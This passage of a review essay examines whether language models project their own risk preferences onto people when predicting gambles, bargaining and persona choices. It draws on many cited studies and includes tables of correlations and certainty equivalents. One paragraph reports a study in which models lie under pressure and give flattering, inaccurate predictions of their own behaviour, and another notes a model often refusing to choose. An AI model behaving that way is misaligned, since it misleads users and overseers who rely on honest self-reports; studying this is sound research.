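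Kocielnik and colleagues' results suggest that the missing test will be harder than it sounds, because the models they studied did not have one risk attitude to shift. Steering patterns built from descriptions of risk-taking people and from broad personality profiles changed the questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 combinations of method, model and questionnaire, but changed the models' choices in none of 40. Patterns built from the models' own choices changed behaviour in all 16 combinations, but had weak, inconsistent effects on the questionnaires. Only 7% of the effect on behaviour carried over from one task to the other.

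A researcher who steered a model with a personality description and saw its forecasts change would therefore not know whether the model's own choices had changed too. A forecast is a verbal answer, like a questionnaire response, so it could follow the model's self-description even if the model's behaviour stayed the same. Kocielnik and colleagues also combined patterns to make a model describe itself as cautious while it took more risks, or the reverse, and succeeded in 69% to 89% of the combinations they built for that purpose. Asking such a model to forecast other people's gambles would show whether its predictions follow its behaviour or its self-description. If they followed neither, its errors would have to come from something else, such as a wrong theory of how people choose.

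## Assuming that other people choose rationally

The best-documented wrong theory of this kind is that people work out which option has the higher expected value and take it. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, found that language models largely assume this when they predict people's choices between gambles. If the models choose that way themselves, they may be projecting their own reasoning onto people, or they may have learned a mistaken belief about people that is unrelated to their own choices.

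In gambling experiments, researchers usually use "rational" to mean maximising expected value. The bus driver who would accept $25 in place of a 50% chance of $100 fails that standard when she takes a sure $30 instead of the gamble, even though the $30 has higher expected utility for her than the gamble. Researchers also use "rational" in a weaker sense, to mean that people tend to choose what they value more. A simulator that correctly assumes people are rational in this weaker sense can still be wrong to assume that they maximise expected value.

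### Predicting which gamble people take

Liu and colleagues used a dataset of 13,006 problems offering a choice between two gambles, each answered by at least 15 people. They kept the 9,831 problems that stated all the probabilities and gave participants feedback. They used three tasks to test forward modelling, which means predicting a choice from what is at stake. In the first, the model predicted which gamble a single person would take; in the second, it predicted the percentage of people who would take each gamble; and in the third, it made the choice itself. The models, all from 2024, were GPT-4o, GPT-4-Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and two sizes of Llama 3. Claude did only the first task, because of the cost. Each model answered either immediately or after writing out a chain of thought.

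When GPT-4o used a chain of thought, its predictions for a single person had a correlation of 0.94 with a rule that always picks the gamble with the higher expected value, and 0.61 with people's actual choices. Those choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with the rule. GPT-4o gave one fixed answer per problem in this format, so its mean squared error of 0.028 against the rule means that it departed from the rule on 2.8% of problems, or about 270 of the 9,831.

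Comparing 0.94 with 0.48 somewhat exaggerates the difference, because the human figures are shares, such as 60% choosing one gamble, whereas the rule gives only 0% or 100%. If people calculated expected value with small random errors, they would split almost evenly between nearly tied gambles, which would lower their correlation with the rule. But a constant error rate would not lower it. If 70% of people took the better gamble in every problem, the correlation would be 1. So a figure as low as 0.48 suggests that people's departures from expected value depend on the problem, as prospect theory predicts.

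Asking GPT-4o for percentages slightly lowered its correlation with expected value, to 0.85, and reduced its mean squared error against people's choices from 0.16 to 0.13. Its correlation with those choices did not improve.

When the models answered immediately, their choices did not closely match either the rule or people's choices. GPT-4-Turbo did best, with a correlation of 0.60 with people's choices and 0.41 with the rule. Liu and colleagues fitted 18 models of human choice to its immediate answers. The best fit was a mixture in which GPT-4-Turbo usually used the probabilities as stated but sometimes ignored them. Ignoring them makes a 1% chance of $200 look as good as a coin flip for $200. People also overweight small probabilities, but far less than that.

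The main result is harder to interpret because the prompt described the person as choosing "with the goal of maximizing the amount of dollars received". A simulator that took this literally would have good reason to predict choices by expected value. Doing so would not necessarily be projection, which only covers a shift beyond what the evidence warrants.

The same prompt also said that the person would receive 10% of the outcome as a bonus but pay nothing if the outcome was negative, which should have moved some predictions away from the rule. Suppose she can take a sure $5 or flip a coin to win or lose $20. The flip has an expected value of zero, so under the rule she should take the sure $5. But her expected bonus is $1 from the flip and only 50 cents from the sure $5, so she should flip the coin if she wants the most money. If the dataset has many problems like this, a model that follows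 the rule 97% of the time is calculating the expected value of the stated outcomes without working out which option has the larger expected bonus.

Liu and colleagues also changed the description of the person choosing. Across six profiles that varied age and gender, the correlation between GPT-4o's predictions and the rule stayed between 0.96 and 0.97, but it fell to 0.87 when they asked about a monkey instead. The predictions for monkeys correlated at 0.63 with the choices of real people, compared with 0.53 to 0.55 for the human profiles. GPT-4o could therefore predict departures from expected value that resembled real ones, but it did so more readily when asked about a monkey than about a person.

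### Working back from choices to preferences

Inverse modelling instead infers what someone wants from what she chose. Liu and colleagues adapted an experiment by the psychologists Alan Jern, Christopher Lucas and Charles Kemp (2017), in which participants saw 47 choices between bags of candy. Every chosen bag contained candy X, and participants ranked the choices by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked X.

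The standard account of this inference starts with a forward model and reverses it. The forward model assumes that people usually, but not always, pick the bag they value more:

P(bag j) = exp(U_j) / Σ_k exp(U_k),

where U_j is the total utility of the candies in bag j, and the sum runs over all the bags on offer. Bayes's rule then updates the observer's beliefs about the utilities u:

P(u | choice) ∝ P(choice | u) × P(u).

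Suppose each type of candy is worth either 0 or 2 to the chooser, with equal probability. If she takes X because it is the only bag available, the probability that she likes X stays at 50%. If she takes X over a bag containing A, the probability rises to 69%. If she takes X over a bag containing both A and B, it rises to 73%, because she gave up more to get it.

People's rankings had a correlation of 0.98 with each of two versions of this kind of calculation, one based on the expected utility of X and the other on the probability that X is the favourite. GPT-4-Turbo could not produce a valid ranking of all 47 choices at once, so Liu and colleagues had the models compare all 1,081 pairs and built rankings from the results. With a chain of thought, GPT-4o's ranking had a correlation of 0.97 with people's, and 0.95 and 0.94 with the two calculations. Smaller models did worse, as did models that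 answered immediately.

A harder version replaced the candies with electric shocks. People's answers correlated less with the calculations than before (0.90 and 0.93), and GPT-4o's correlated less still (0.68 and 0.74). But GPT-4o's answers had a correlation of 0.87 with people's, so it shared some of their departures from the Bayesian answer rather than simply applying Bayes's rule.

Liu and colleagues take both experiments as evidence that models treat people as more rational than they are, but only the gambling experiment shows an error. Jern and colleagues designed the inverse task's 47 choices to cover the main ways such a choice can be structured, and nobody compared the inferences with a real chooser's tastes. The inverse task also involves no risk, so it requires only the weaker sense of rationality. Someone who believed that most people dislike gambling could give the same rankings.

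### Projection or a shared theory

Projection offers a simple explanation of the gambling results, because the models chose for themselves much as they predicted others would. The table shows correlations with the expected-value rule for the four models that did both tasks. The correlation for people's actual choices was 0.48.

| Model | Own choice, immediate | Prediction, immediate | Own choice, with reasoning | Prediction, with reasoning |
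|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4o | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.93 | 0.94 |

When each model wrote out its reasoning, its own choices moved towards expected value, and so did its predictions of the other person's choices, even though the description of that person stayed the same. This is consistent with projection, but the chain of thought could also have changed the predictions directly. A model that reasons step by step about any two gambles will probably multiply payoffs by probabilities, whoever is choosing, so its predictions would match its choices even if neither influenced the other. Both prompts also stated the goal of maximising dollars, which is another reason to expect the choices and predictions to match.

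The table shows no sign that the models adjusted for the difference between themselves and people. A simulator that started from its own choice and moved part of the way towards the human pattern would follow expected value less closely when predicting than when choosing. With reasoning, three of the four models followed it slightly more closely when predicting. Projection alone could explain this only if the weight w on the model's own choice were about 1, as though the models knew nothing about how people gamble. GPT-4o's predictions for monkeys suggest that it did know something about how people gamble.

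Liu and colleagues instead prefer the explanation that the models have absorbed people's assumption that others choose rationally. Editing removes mistakes from books and articles, so the training text may make people look more logical than they are. Human raters may then reward answers that match how they expect people to behave. If they are right, a model's own choices could change without affecting its predictions about people.

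Studies of human predictors by Faro and Rottenstreich and others only partly support this account, because people still expect others to show a weaker form of the fourfold pattern. GPT-4o broke the expected-value rule in only 3% of problems, which seems too few if it had learned this theory accurately. Liu and colleagues had no human predictions for the same gambles, so they could not measure the difference.

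Models' predictions about themselves provide some indirect evidence, because a model that predicts others by considering how it would choose should be especially good at predicting itself. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort (2026) ran models through nine evaluations of behaviours such as giving in to pushback or lying under pressure, and asked them to predict how often they would behave that way. Even when the models saw the exact test items, their predictions correlated with their behaviour at only 0.24. Their predictions about "capable AI agents in general" did just as well, at 0.28, and other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour at least as well as its own answers did. Blandfort concludes that the answers mostly reflect a general theory of AI assistants, with a bias towards flattering descriptions.

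These evaluations did not involve gambles, but they are evidence against one form of projection, in which a model inspects its own tendencies and attributes them to someone else. They do not rule out the form that simulation theory describes, in which the model runs the same computation for itself and for others without any self-knowledge.

*LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (Kim, 2025) tested 28 models in a number-guessing game where lower guesses imply deeper strategic reasoning. Of these, 21 guessed about 20 against humans and typically 0 against other AI models. They expected people to reason less deeply than AI models do, so they were not simply projecting their own reasoning onto everyone.

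### What changes after post-training

Liu and colleagues tested only post-trained models, so their results can't show whether the pull towards expected value comes from the original training text or from later training. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared 120 base models with post-trained models from the same developers. The models predicted 10,050 decisions people had made in multi-round games. The games included bargaining over a sum of money, deciding whether to trust a seller, negotiating a price, and two classic games of cooperation and coordination.

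The researchers gave each model the game so far and recorded the probabilities it assigned to possible next words, such as "accept" and "reject". They calculated the correlation between these probabilities and what people did, and compared the results for pairs of base and post-trained models. They excluded pairs in which either model gave too little probability to valid answers, or in which both predicted badly. The base model's probabilities correlated more strongly with people's choices in 213 of the remaining 235 comparisons, and the post-trained model's did in the other 22.

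Prompt format does not explain this. Base models still won about five to one when both models received plain text, and when both received the chat format that only the post-trained model had learned to use. But the result reversed in simpler settings.

| Decisions predicted | Base model better | Post-trained model better |
|---|---|---|
| Games of several rounds, overall | 213 | 22 |
| Bargaining, first round | 32 | 61 |
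| Bargaining, later rounds | 82 | 4 |
| Negotiation, first round | 33 | 39 |
| Negotiation, later rounds | 56 | 1 |
| Persuasion, first round | 23 | 30 |
| Persuasion, later rounds | 31 | 8 |
| One-shot games | 14 | 57 |
| Lotteries | 28 | 62 |

Shapira and colleagues attribute the reversal to a pull towards the normative answer, which is what a theory or a human rater would recommend rather than what people do. The Nash equilibrium, in which no player can do better by changing only her own strategy, is a natural normative benchmark for one-shot games. People's choices in the 2,416 one-shot games correlated at 0.62 with this benchmark. The average correlation was 0.41 for the post-trained models' predictions and 0.28 for the base models'. Moving towards the equilibrium therefore helped models predict choices in these games. After several rounds, people start to return favours and punish bad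 offers, and the same pull makes predictions less accurate.

If post-training had simply damaged what the models knew about people, the post-trained models should have lost everywhere. A standard result about training with rewards suggests how they could lose selectively. In theory, the best model under such training gives each answer x the probability

p_new(x) ∝ p_base(x) × exp(reward(x) / β),

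where β sets how strongly the developer penalises any drift from the base model. Suppose the base model gives a 40% chance that a bargainer will reject a stingy offer out of spite. If acceptance earns a reward 1 point higher than rejection and β is 0.5, acceptance gains a factor of e², or about 7.4. The predicted chance of rejection then falls to about 8%. Spiteful rejections have not vanished from the model's knowledge, but they now count for much less in its predictions.

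However, raters score an assistant's replies, not its forecasts of how bargainers behave. The formula can explain the results only if a preference learned for the assistant's own conduct carries over to its predictions about others, which would be projection of the default disposition. Post-training may instead teach the model that people in general are cooperative and sensible. Shapira and colleagues did not measure what the models would choose for themselves, so they can't distinguish between these explanations. Telling the models to predict what a human would do made little difference, and base models still won 105 to 3 in bargaining and negotiation.

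Post-trained models that favour expected value should predict people's gambles badly if they project that preference, but on lotteries they beat their base models 62 to 28. One reason may be that expected value is a decent first guess at what people choose. Its correlation with people's choices was 0.48 in Liu's data, so a base model that can hardly compare two gambles can improve by moving towards it. Shapira and colleagues also had the models answer without reasoning, and even GPT-4o's predictions followed expected value only loosely when it answered immediately. The two papers are therefore compatible, since post-training can improve a poor prediction and a chain of thought can then push it too far towards expected value.

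"Normative" also has two meanings in this argument. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, the Nash equilibrium is for both players to betray each other, but a rater who values cooperation would prefer them not to, and a model can't be pulled fully towards both. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) reports a similar mixture in how models play. They divide money more fairly than people do and cooperate more often, but also choose closer to the equilibrium in number-guessing games. The paper suggests that human decisions consist of a classical rational baseline plus a correction, and that models reproduce only the baseline. If so, models could make overly rational predictions without any projection. But a purely self-interested player would keep all the money when free to do so, so the fairer splits need some other explanation.

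Results also depend on how researchers score the predictions. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, tested three model families on transcripts of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants. They found that post-training made predictions worse in every domain they examined, including domains with no repeated interaction between players. They scored the predictions by log-likelihood, which heavily penalises confident mistakes. Suppose 70% of people take a gamble. A model that assigns this choice a 99% probability receives an average penalty of 1.39, while one that always assigns 50% receives 0.69. Correlation would not detect this overconfidence if the model still ranked the problems correctly.

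Overconfidence is only part of the explanation, because Binz and colleagues found that post-trained models also identify the most common human answer less often than base models do. The average effects were small, at 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for those trained to reason. The gap grew in newer models, from 0.02 in the Qwen2 family to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, and was largest in experiments on language and reasoning. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models pick up human shortcuts from text and that training for correct answers overwrites them.

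### Reasoning models and conversational models

If models project their own way of choosing onto others, their errors should depend on how they choose, and two kinds of model now differ sharply in how they do so. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave 20 models and 360 people in the United States the same choices between gambles, built from three pairs. They varied the order, whether the money was a gain or a loss, and whether participants had to explain their choices.

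Models trained to reason, such as GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, behaved almost like expected-value maximisers, with correlations with expected value between 0.86 and 1. Conversational models, such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had correlations below 0.5, and the order of the options and their framing as gains or losses affected them much more. They were only slightly closer to people than the reasoning models were. Among the leading models, Claude Haiku 4.5 matched people most closely, at 0.42. People's choices had a correlation of only 0.14 with expected value, probably because Ge and colleagues picked gambles on which people tend to depart from it.

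The paper's title refers to the gap between descriptions and histories. A description might offer a 70% chance of $100, while a history lists the outcomes of past draws, for example 15 payments of $100 and 5 of nothing. When given histories, all the leading models made choices that were further from expected value and closer to people's. The shift was large for conversational models and mostly modest for the leading reasoning models, although smaller open reasoning models also changed a lot. People's own choices moved closer to expected value when they saw histories. Models therefore maximise expected value partly because they see the probabilities written down.

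Training for mathematics seems to be the main cause of the split. Ge and colleagues compared open models with different training and found that the mathematical version of Qwen2.5 7B was far closer to expected value than the conversational version, with the same difference in two other model families. Asking a conversational model for a mathematical explanation did not have the same effect as mathematical training. A one-sentence explanation usually brought its choices closer to expected value, while a mathematical one often moved them back.

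The researchers also fitted prospect theory to the choices. In their main version, GPT-5.1 and people had almost the same attitude to risk and weighted probabilities almost identically, but GPT-5.1 chose more consistently. It nearly always chose the option with the higher fitted value, while people chose almost at random between losses. Another version of the theory fitted about as well, but it implied that people were extremely risk-averse. With so few pairs of gambles, the data can't show whether the models differ from people in their preferences or in how reliably they act on them.

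*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade et al., 2026) also found that models maximise expected value by default when they reason before answering. Its main test model, Qwen3 4B, switched sharply from a sure sum to a gamble as soon as the gamble's expected value was higher. However, it nearly always preferred a known 50% chance to a bet with unknown probabilities. Like the difference between descriptions and histories, this suggests that the model maximises expected value when it has numbers to multiply.

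Neither paper asked the models to predict anyone else's choices, so neither shows projection. But if the models do project, these results suggest that the mathematical version of Qwen2.5 should predict choices closer to expected value than the conversational version predicts for the same person, when both answer immediately. Comparing them would be close to the missing test described earlier. It would need the same check on people whose past choices the prompt describes in detail, because mathematical training could also make the model calculate more no matter who is choosing.

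When studies use models as stand-ins for people, the models sometimes also choose more rationally than people do, but not consistently. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) replicated experiments on business decisions and found that simulated participants were on average closer to the optimal decision than real ones. In one experiment, people forecast demand from past sales. The ideal response to a new surprise was 0 in a stable market and 0.94 in an unstable one, while people's responses were 0.59 and 0.89. All the models reacted less than people in both markets, which put them closer to the ideal in the stable market but further from it in the unstable one. A general tendency to react too little therefore explains the result better than rationality does. Simulated choices between gambles can also differ from people's in the other direction. In *Can Large Language Models Capture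 Human Risk Preferences?* (2025), GPT-4o and o1-mini predicted more risk aversion than people showed.

Shopping choices are another exception. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) had 12 models choose between a standard and a premium version of a product. The average model was more than twice as likely to choose the premium version when the prompt presented the purchase as a treat rather than a routine need. People respond to such cues in the same direction. The paper tests the theory that they do so because seeing a purchase as a treat makes them care more about quality and less about price. Among the ten models in which the researchers could measure this, only 26% of the combinations of model and cue showed both changes. The theory therefore mostly failed to explain the models' choices even though they resembled people's, which suggests that matching answers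 are weak evidence that a model reached them as a person would.

### Copying choices that reveal no preference

A model's choices and its predictions could also agree because information about people affects the model's own choices. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, found this reverse of projection in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 72B. They told the models about an invented country whose two currencies, Tenits and Tanas, had exactly the same value, but where people preferred, for example, 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas. The models then chose for themselves between a sure sum in one currency and a lottery that paid 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas with equal probability.

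The lottery is always worth 10 units, so a sure 10 units is equally good in either currency. But 37.5% of the simulated participants took the sure 10 in the currency people preferred and refused it in the other. Even when the sure sum was only 5 units, half the lottery's value, 17% still followed people's preference.

Copying a popular currency might be reasonable if people had some unstated reason to like it. The next experiment removed that justification. Its prompt said that people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas, which anyone would if the currencies were worth the same, so the choice does not show that people like Tenits more. The models still favoured Tenits about as strongly as before, and in every explanation it gave, GPT-4o treated the choice as a sign that people preferred that currency. It therefore failed at inverse modelling on a problem that looks easier than many of Jern's 47.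 GPT-4o's close agreement with people on the candy task does not mean that it reliably separates what someone chose from why she chose it.

Yechiam and Tarabeih then described to the models a fictitious experiment on coin flips in which participants could win $6 or lose between $2 and $7. In one version most people avoided flips with large losses, and in the other most accepted them. The models' choices moved in the same direction. Qwen weighted losses 1.74 times as heavily as gains after reading about cautious participants, and about 0.94 times as heavily after reading about bold ones. Whether the experiment had 10,583 participants or 43 made no significant difference. A careful reader would give the smaller sample less weight, much as Dawes's rule does.

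The models copied loss aversion even when it was described as a bias. GPT-4o gave losses a weight of 1.79 after reading the abstract of a meta-analysis that put people's average weight at 1.96. Its weight was 1.04 after an abstract that found almost no loss aversion, and 1.09 with no abstract. But the prompt told the models to answer using only the information provided, so they may partly have been following that instruction. The currency experiments are better evidence of copying because they contained no such instruction.

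In the currency experiments, the models copied less when copying lowered their expected value. With the coin flips, they copied most when they had only a weak preference to begin with. When the researchers had GPT-4o answer all the coin-flip questions together, the description of other people affected its choice only where the possible gain and loss were equal, so copying did not lower expected value. Both expected value and the example of other people influence these models, and how much each matters depends on how a researcher asks the question.

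This limits what a comparison of choices and predictions can show. If a researcher describes cautious customers, and the model both chooses cautiously and predicts caution in others, it may be projecting, or the description may have made its own choices cautious. To distinguish the two, she would need to measure the model's own choices in a separate session, before describing the people it has to predict.

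## Risk attitudes the model has and risk attitudes it is asked to play

Measuring a model's own choices in a separate session helps only if those choices are consistent across gambles. A model that is cautious with large bets and bold with small ones has no single attitude to project, and a researcher could match its default attitude to almost any wrong prediction by picking the right gamble.

### Fifty models and five tasks

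Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, looked for a stable risk attitude in 50 models. They gave each model five tasks, 100 times each. In two tasks, the model described itself by choosing a label such as "risk-averse" or by rating its willingness to take risks from 0 to 10. In the other three, it bet part of $10, picked one of six gambles that ranged from a sure $28 to a coin flip between $2 and $70, and divided $100 between a stock index fund and Treasury bonds.

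The models' average self-ratings differed widely, from 0 to 8.11, and some models called themselves risk-averse more than 70% of the time. Their ranking was fairly stable when the stakes rose. A model's rank in the fund task explained 95% of the variation in ranks when the sums were 100 times larger, though the figure was only 51% in the betting task and 45% in the coin-flip task. Models that more often called themselves risk-loving bet more, but how often they called themselves risk-averse had no significant relation to the size of their bets.

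The betting task's payoff is ambiguous, which could make a risk-neutral model look risk-averse. The player loses her stake 67% of the time and otherwise wins "two and a half times the amount you bet". If she also gets her stake back when she wins, each dollar bet gains 15.5 cents on average, and a risk-neutral agent should bet all $10. If the winnings include the stake, each dollar loses 17.5 cents on average, and the agent should bet nothing.

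Ouyang and colleagues then tested whether safety training causes caution. They further trained five models on 178 example questions about being harmless, helpful and honest. The effect was largest in Mistral 7B, a small open model that started with few safety constraints. Its average bet fell from $5.65 to $1.05 and its self-rating from 6.28 to 4.05. Training on helpfulness or honesty alone also made Mistral call itself risk-averse every time, although those examples don't contain the word "risk".

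Across the five models, a 10% rise in correct answers to ethical questions was associated with 2% to 8% less risk-taking. Each model gave 500 answers, but the sample includes only five models. GPT-4o, which already answered more than 90% of the ethical questions correctly, barely changed.

The paper reports that Mistral's new caution persists even when a prompt asks for a different attitude. The researchers told the model which risk attitude to adopt and asked how much it would put in the index fund, on a scale from 0 to 10.

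| Version of Mistral | No instruction | Told to be risk-loving | Told to be risk-neutral | Told to be risk-averse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.84 | 7.23 | 4.32 | 3.56 |
| Trained on all three principles | 3.49 | 3.92 | 3.43 | 3.61 |

An assigned attitude is a very short persona, and the training changed the model's default while the persona stayed the same, so this is close to a test of projection. If the model projected with weight w, investments under all three assigned attitudes should have fallen by the same amount, w times the 2.35-point fall in the default. Instead, the risk-loving figure fell by 3.31 points, the neutral one fell by 0.89 and the risk-averse one rose slightly. The model seems to have mostly stopped following the instruction, rather than making every character more cautious. The version trained only on harmlessness followed instructions better than the original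 did. In the betting task, it staked $9.00 when told to be risk-loving and $0.10 when told to be risk-averse, compared with $8.16 and $1.78 for the original.

### Cautious models and company forecasts

Ouyang and colleagues also had the models forecast other people's decisions. The models read transcripts of S&P 500 companies' earnings calls from 2015 to 2019 and judged how each company planned to change its capital spending over the next year. A score of 1 meant a substantial increase and −1 a substantial cut. The original Mistral's scores averaged 0.124. The average fell to 0.050 after harmlessness training and to 0.001 after training on all three principles.

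This resembles the missing test described earlier, except that the training targeted ethics rather than risk. The model became more cautious and, given the same evidence, forecast lower investment by other people, as would be expected if it were projecting.

The details fit projection badly, though. Greater caution should lower the scores but leave the companies in roughly the same order, whereas the trained models' scores had almost no correlation with the original model's. The answer "no information is provided" also counted as 0, so an average near zero may mean that a model mostly gave that answer. GPT-4o's results are stronger evidence against projection. Its scores also fell to nearly zero after the full training, even though its own risk attitude had hardly changed, so something else must have lowered its forecasts.

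### Why other studies find neutral or bold models

Hartley, Hamill and colleagues (2025), in *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour*, found that GPT-4o was almost exactly risk-neutral. They asked for its certainty equivalent, the sure sum it would consider as good as a gamble, and the answer nearly always equalled the gamble's expected value. Their prompt invited the model to think step by step, whereas Ouyang and colleagues had deliberately left out such invitations and asked for answers without reasoning.

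The results also depend on the model. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) used the Cambridge Gambling Task, in which players know the possible gains and losses before they bet. One GPT model and Gemini were more risk-averse than people, while Claude, DeepSeek and a second GPT model were less risk-averse.

Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, systematically varied the wording and format. In their basic gamble, the model chose between a 50% chance of 20 tokens and a sure sum of 5 to 15 tokens. Because the sure sums rose in steps of one token, a model that followed expected value would have a measured certainty equivalent of about 9.5. OpenAI's full-size models moved towards that figure over time. GPT-4.1 had a certainty equivalent of 7.57, while GPT-5.1 reached 9.29 and GPT-5.6 reached 9.49.

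Older models came closer to risk neutrality when they saw all the guaranteed amounts together or wrote out their reasoning first, both of which make expected value easier to calculate. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that newer models answer more consistently because they calculate expected value however the question is worded. If so, a stable result does not mean that the model has a settled attitude to risk.

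Claude Opus 5 was more cautious than the other recent models, and its certainty equivalent changed by up to 1.46 tokens depending on whether the choices were presented together or one at a time. Its successor, Opus 5.5, often refused to choose.

A model that looks risk-neutral at small stakes may not be neutral at large ones. GPT-5.6 Sol showed no risk aversion when a gamble's expected value was $10, but when it was $10 million, the model would accept a sure payment about 8% below that value. Claude Sonnet 5's discount rose from 10% to 24% over the same range, while Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick stayed close to neutral. Constant relative risk aversion implies the same discount at every scale, so no single coefficient r describes the models whose discount grows with the stakes.

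A model without a fixed r can still be consistently bolder or more cautious than other models. Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, tested six models and 100 people on flying a drone in wind, assigning priority to patients and allocating investments. Participants rated how risky the situation was and then chose an action, so the researchers could compare actions at the same level of perceived risk. Five models ranked in the same order of boldness in all three tasks. The sixth, Grok 4, was the boldest with the drone and the most cautious in the other two. The sample of models is small, and the order is fully consistent only when Grok 4 is excluded, but the results suggest that some default risk attitudes carry over between quite different decisions.

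A test for projection should therefore measure the model's default risk attitude using the same task, stakes and answer format as the prediction. GPT-4o's risk neutrality when it reasons aloud is weak evidence of the attitude it might project when it has to answer in one word.

### Choosing for a human

Mikaelson and colleagues also had nine models choose on behalf of a human or another AI by estimating what the recipient would prefer. The table shows the certainty equivalents in tokens.

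| Model | For itself | For a human | For another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 | 9.18 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | 9.48 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 8.34 | 9.58 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.10 | 9.50 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.44 | 9.58 | 9.86 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.64 | 9.46 | 9.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9.50 | 9.48 | 9.50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.50 |
| Qwen3 8B | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.58 |

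The last four models did not reliably distinguish between themselves and a human. People are usually risk-averse, so this error is in the direction that projection would produce. But the models would also produce the same figures if they chose the higher expected value for any recipient.

The other models' own attitudes cannot explain much of the variation in their figures for a human. Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.6 Sol chose almost identically for themselves, but their figures for a human ranged from 7.76 to 9.50. The difference must come from their beliefs about people or from how carefully they treat someone else's tokens. Mikaelson and colleagues interpret the shift as a belief that humans are more risk-averse. It could also be an ethical rule against gambling with other people's property, which would require no belief about those people's tastes.

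### Three ways to get a character wrong

A persona prompt gives the model more detail than a prompt that only says "a human", but it also allows more kinds of error. Suppose a model would itself accept no less than $50 in place of a 50% chance of $100, and a prompt asks it to play a cautious bus driver whose minimum would be $25. If the model answers $40 in her role, its own risk attitude may be influencing the answer. If it answers $5, it has exaggerated her caution into a stereotype. If it answers $25 but also makes her prefer grey phone cases, it has extended her caution to an unrelated preference.

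Of these effects, only the influence of the model's own default on the persona's choices is projection. Exaggeration and spillover come from the model's associations with the persona, so they can occur even if the model has no preference of its own about gambles or phone cases.

### Lottery choices in four cities

*Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* compared simulated choices with those of 64 people in Sydney, 997 in Hong Kong, 101 taxi drivers in Dhaka and 145 people in Nanjing. GPT-4o and o1-mini received each respondent's age, gender, education, income and city, then made nine or ten lottery choices as that person. The table shows the estimated r, where higher values mean more risk aversion.

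| City | Real respondents | GPT-4o | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 0.420 | 1.387 | 0.641 |
| Hong Kong | 0.765 | 1.620 | 0.509 |
| Dhaka | 0.310 | 0.825 | 0.802 |
| Nanjing | 0.130 | 0.357 | 0.229 |

One of the Sydney lotteries was a coin flip between $0.50 and $20, worth $10.25 on average. A person with r = 0.420 would accept about $7.30 instead of the flip, while o1-mini's simulated respondents would accept about $5.60 and GPT-4o's about $1.70. The simulated respondents were more risk-averse than the real ones in every case except Hong Kong, where o1-mini's were less risk-averse.

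In all four cities, GPT-4o's simulated people had a higher r than the real respondents. If GPT-4o were projecting the neutral attitude that Hartley and colleagues measured, their r would be between zero and the real figure, so this looks more like exaggerated caution than projection. The caution appeared even though the prompt told the model to focus on differences in expected value. However, GPT-4o had to answer without showing its reasoning, and the paper does not report its choices on these lotteries without a persona. If its default in that format is very cautious, it could still be projecting. In Hong Kong, o1-mini's r was between zero and the real figure, as projection of a neutral default would predict, but that is one result out of eight.

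When the researchers described the Nanjing respondents in Chinese instead of English, GPT-4o's r rose from 0.357 to 0.951, much further from the real 0.130. The respondents were the same, so the extra caution cannot reflect anything about them. It is projection only if GPT-4o also becomes more cautious in Chinese when it chooses for itself, which the researchers did not test.

### Gender, age and personality

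How a model describes a persona's attitude to risk can have little to do with how it plays that persona. Liu, Yang and Tam (2025), in *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*, asked Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B to state the risk attitudes of 400 invented personas, half men and half women. Llama labelled 44% of the men risk-loving but only 4% of the women, and it labelled 94.5% of the women risk-averse. OLMo's labels differed by gender in a similar way. Older personas also received the risk-averse label more often.

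Research also finds women more risk-averse on average, but labelling 19 out of 20 women risk-averse leaves little room for differences among them and looks like a stereotype. Liu and colleagues had no real people matching the personas to compare with, so they could not measure the exaggeration. They also compared different life stories instead of changing the gender within one story. Another language model wrote the stories and may have given the men more adventurous jobs and hobbies.

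The gap between men and women shrank when the models had to invest. Llama put an average of $6.33 out of $10 into a stock fund when playing the men and $5.11 when playing the women. The gap disappeared in a third task, where the models compared gambles with lists of guaranteed amounts. Liu and colleagues fitted prospect theory to these choices, and the table shows the average results.

| Model and personas | α (value of gains) | λ (weight of losses) |
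|---|---|---|
| Llama, men | 1.218 | 0.516 |
| Llama, women | 1.219 | 0.491 |
| OLMo, men | 1.005 | 1.028 |
| OLMo, women | 1.005 | 1.038 |

Llama's α above 1 implies risk seeking for gains, and its λ implies that losses weigh only about half as much as equal gains. People usually show the opposite on both measures. OLMo's figures are all close to 1, as they would be for an agent that follows expected value. The personas hardly mattered. Both models received the same ones, so the large difference between their results must come from the models.

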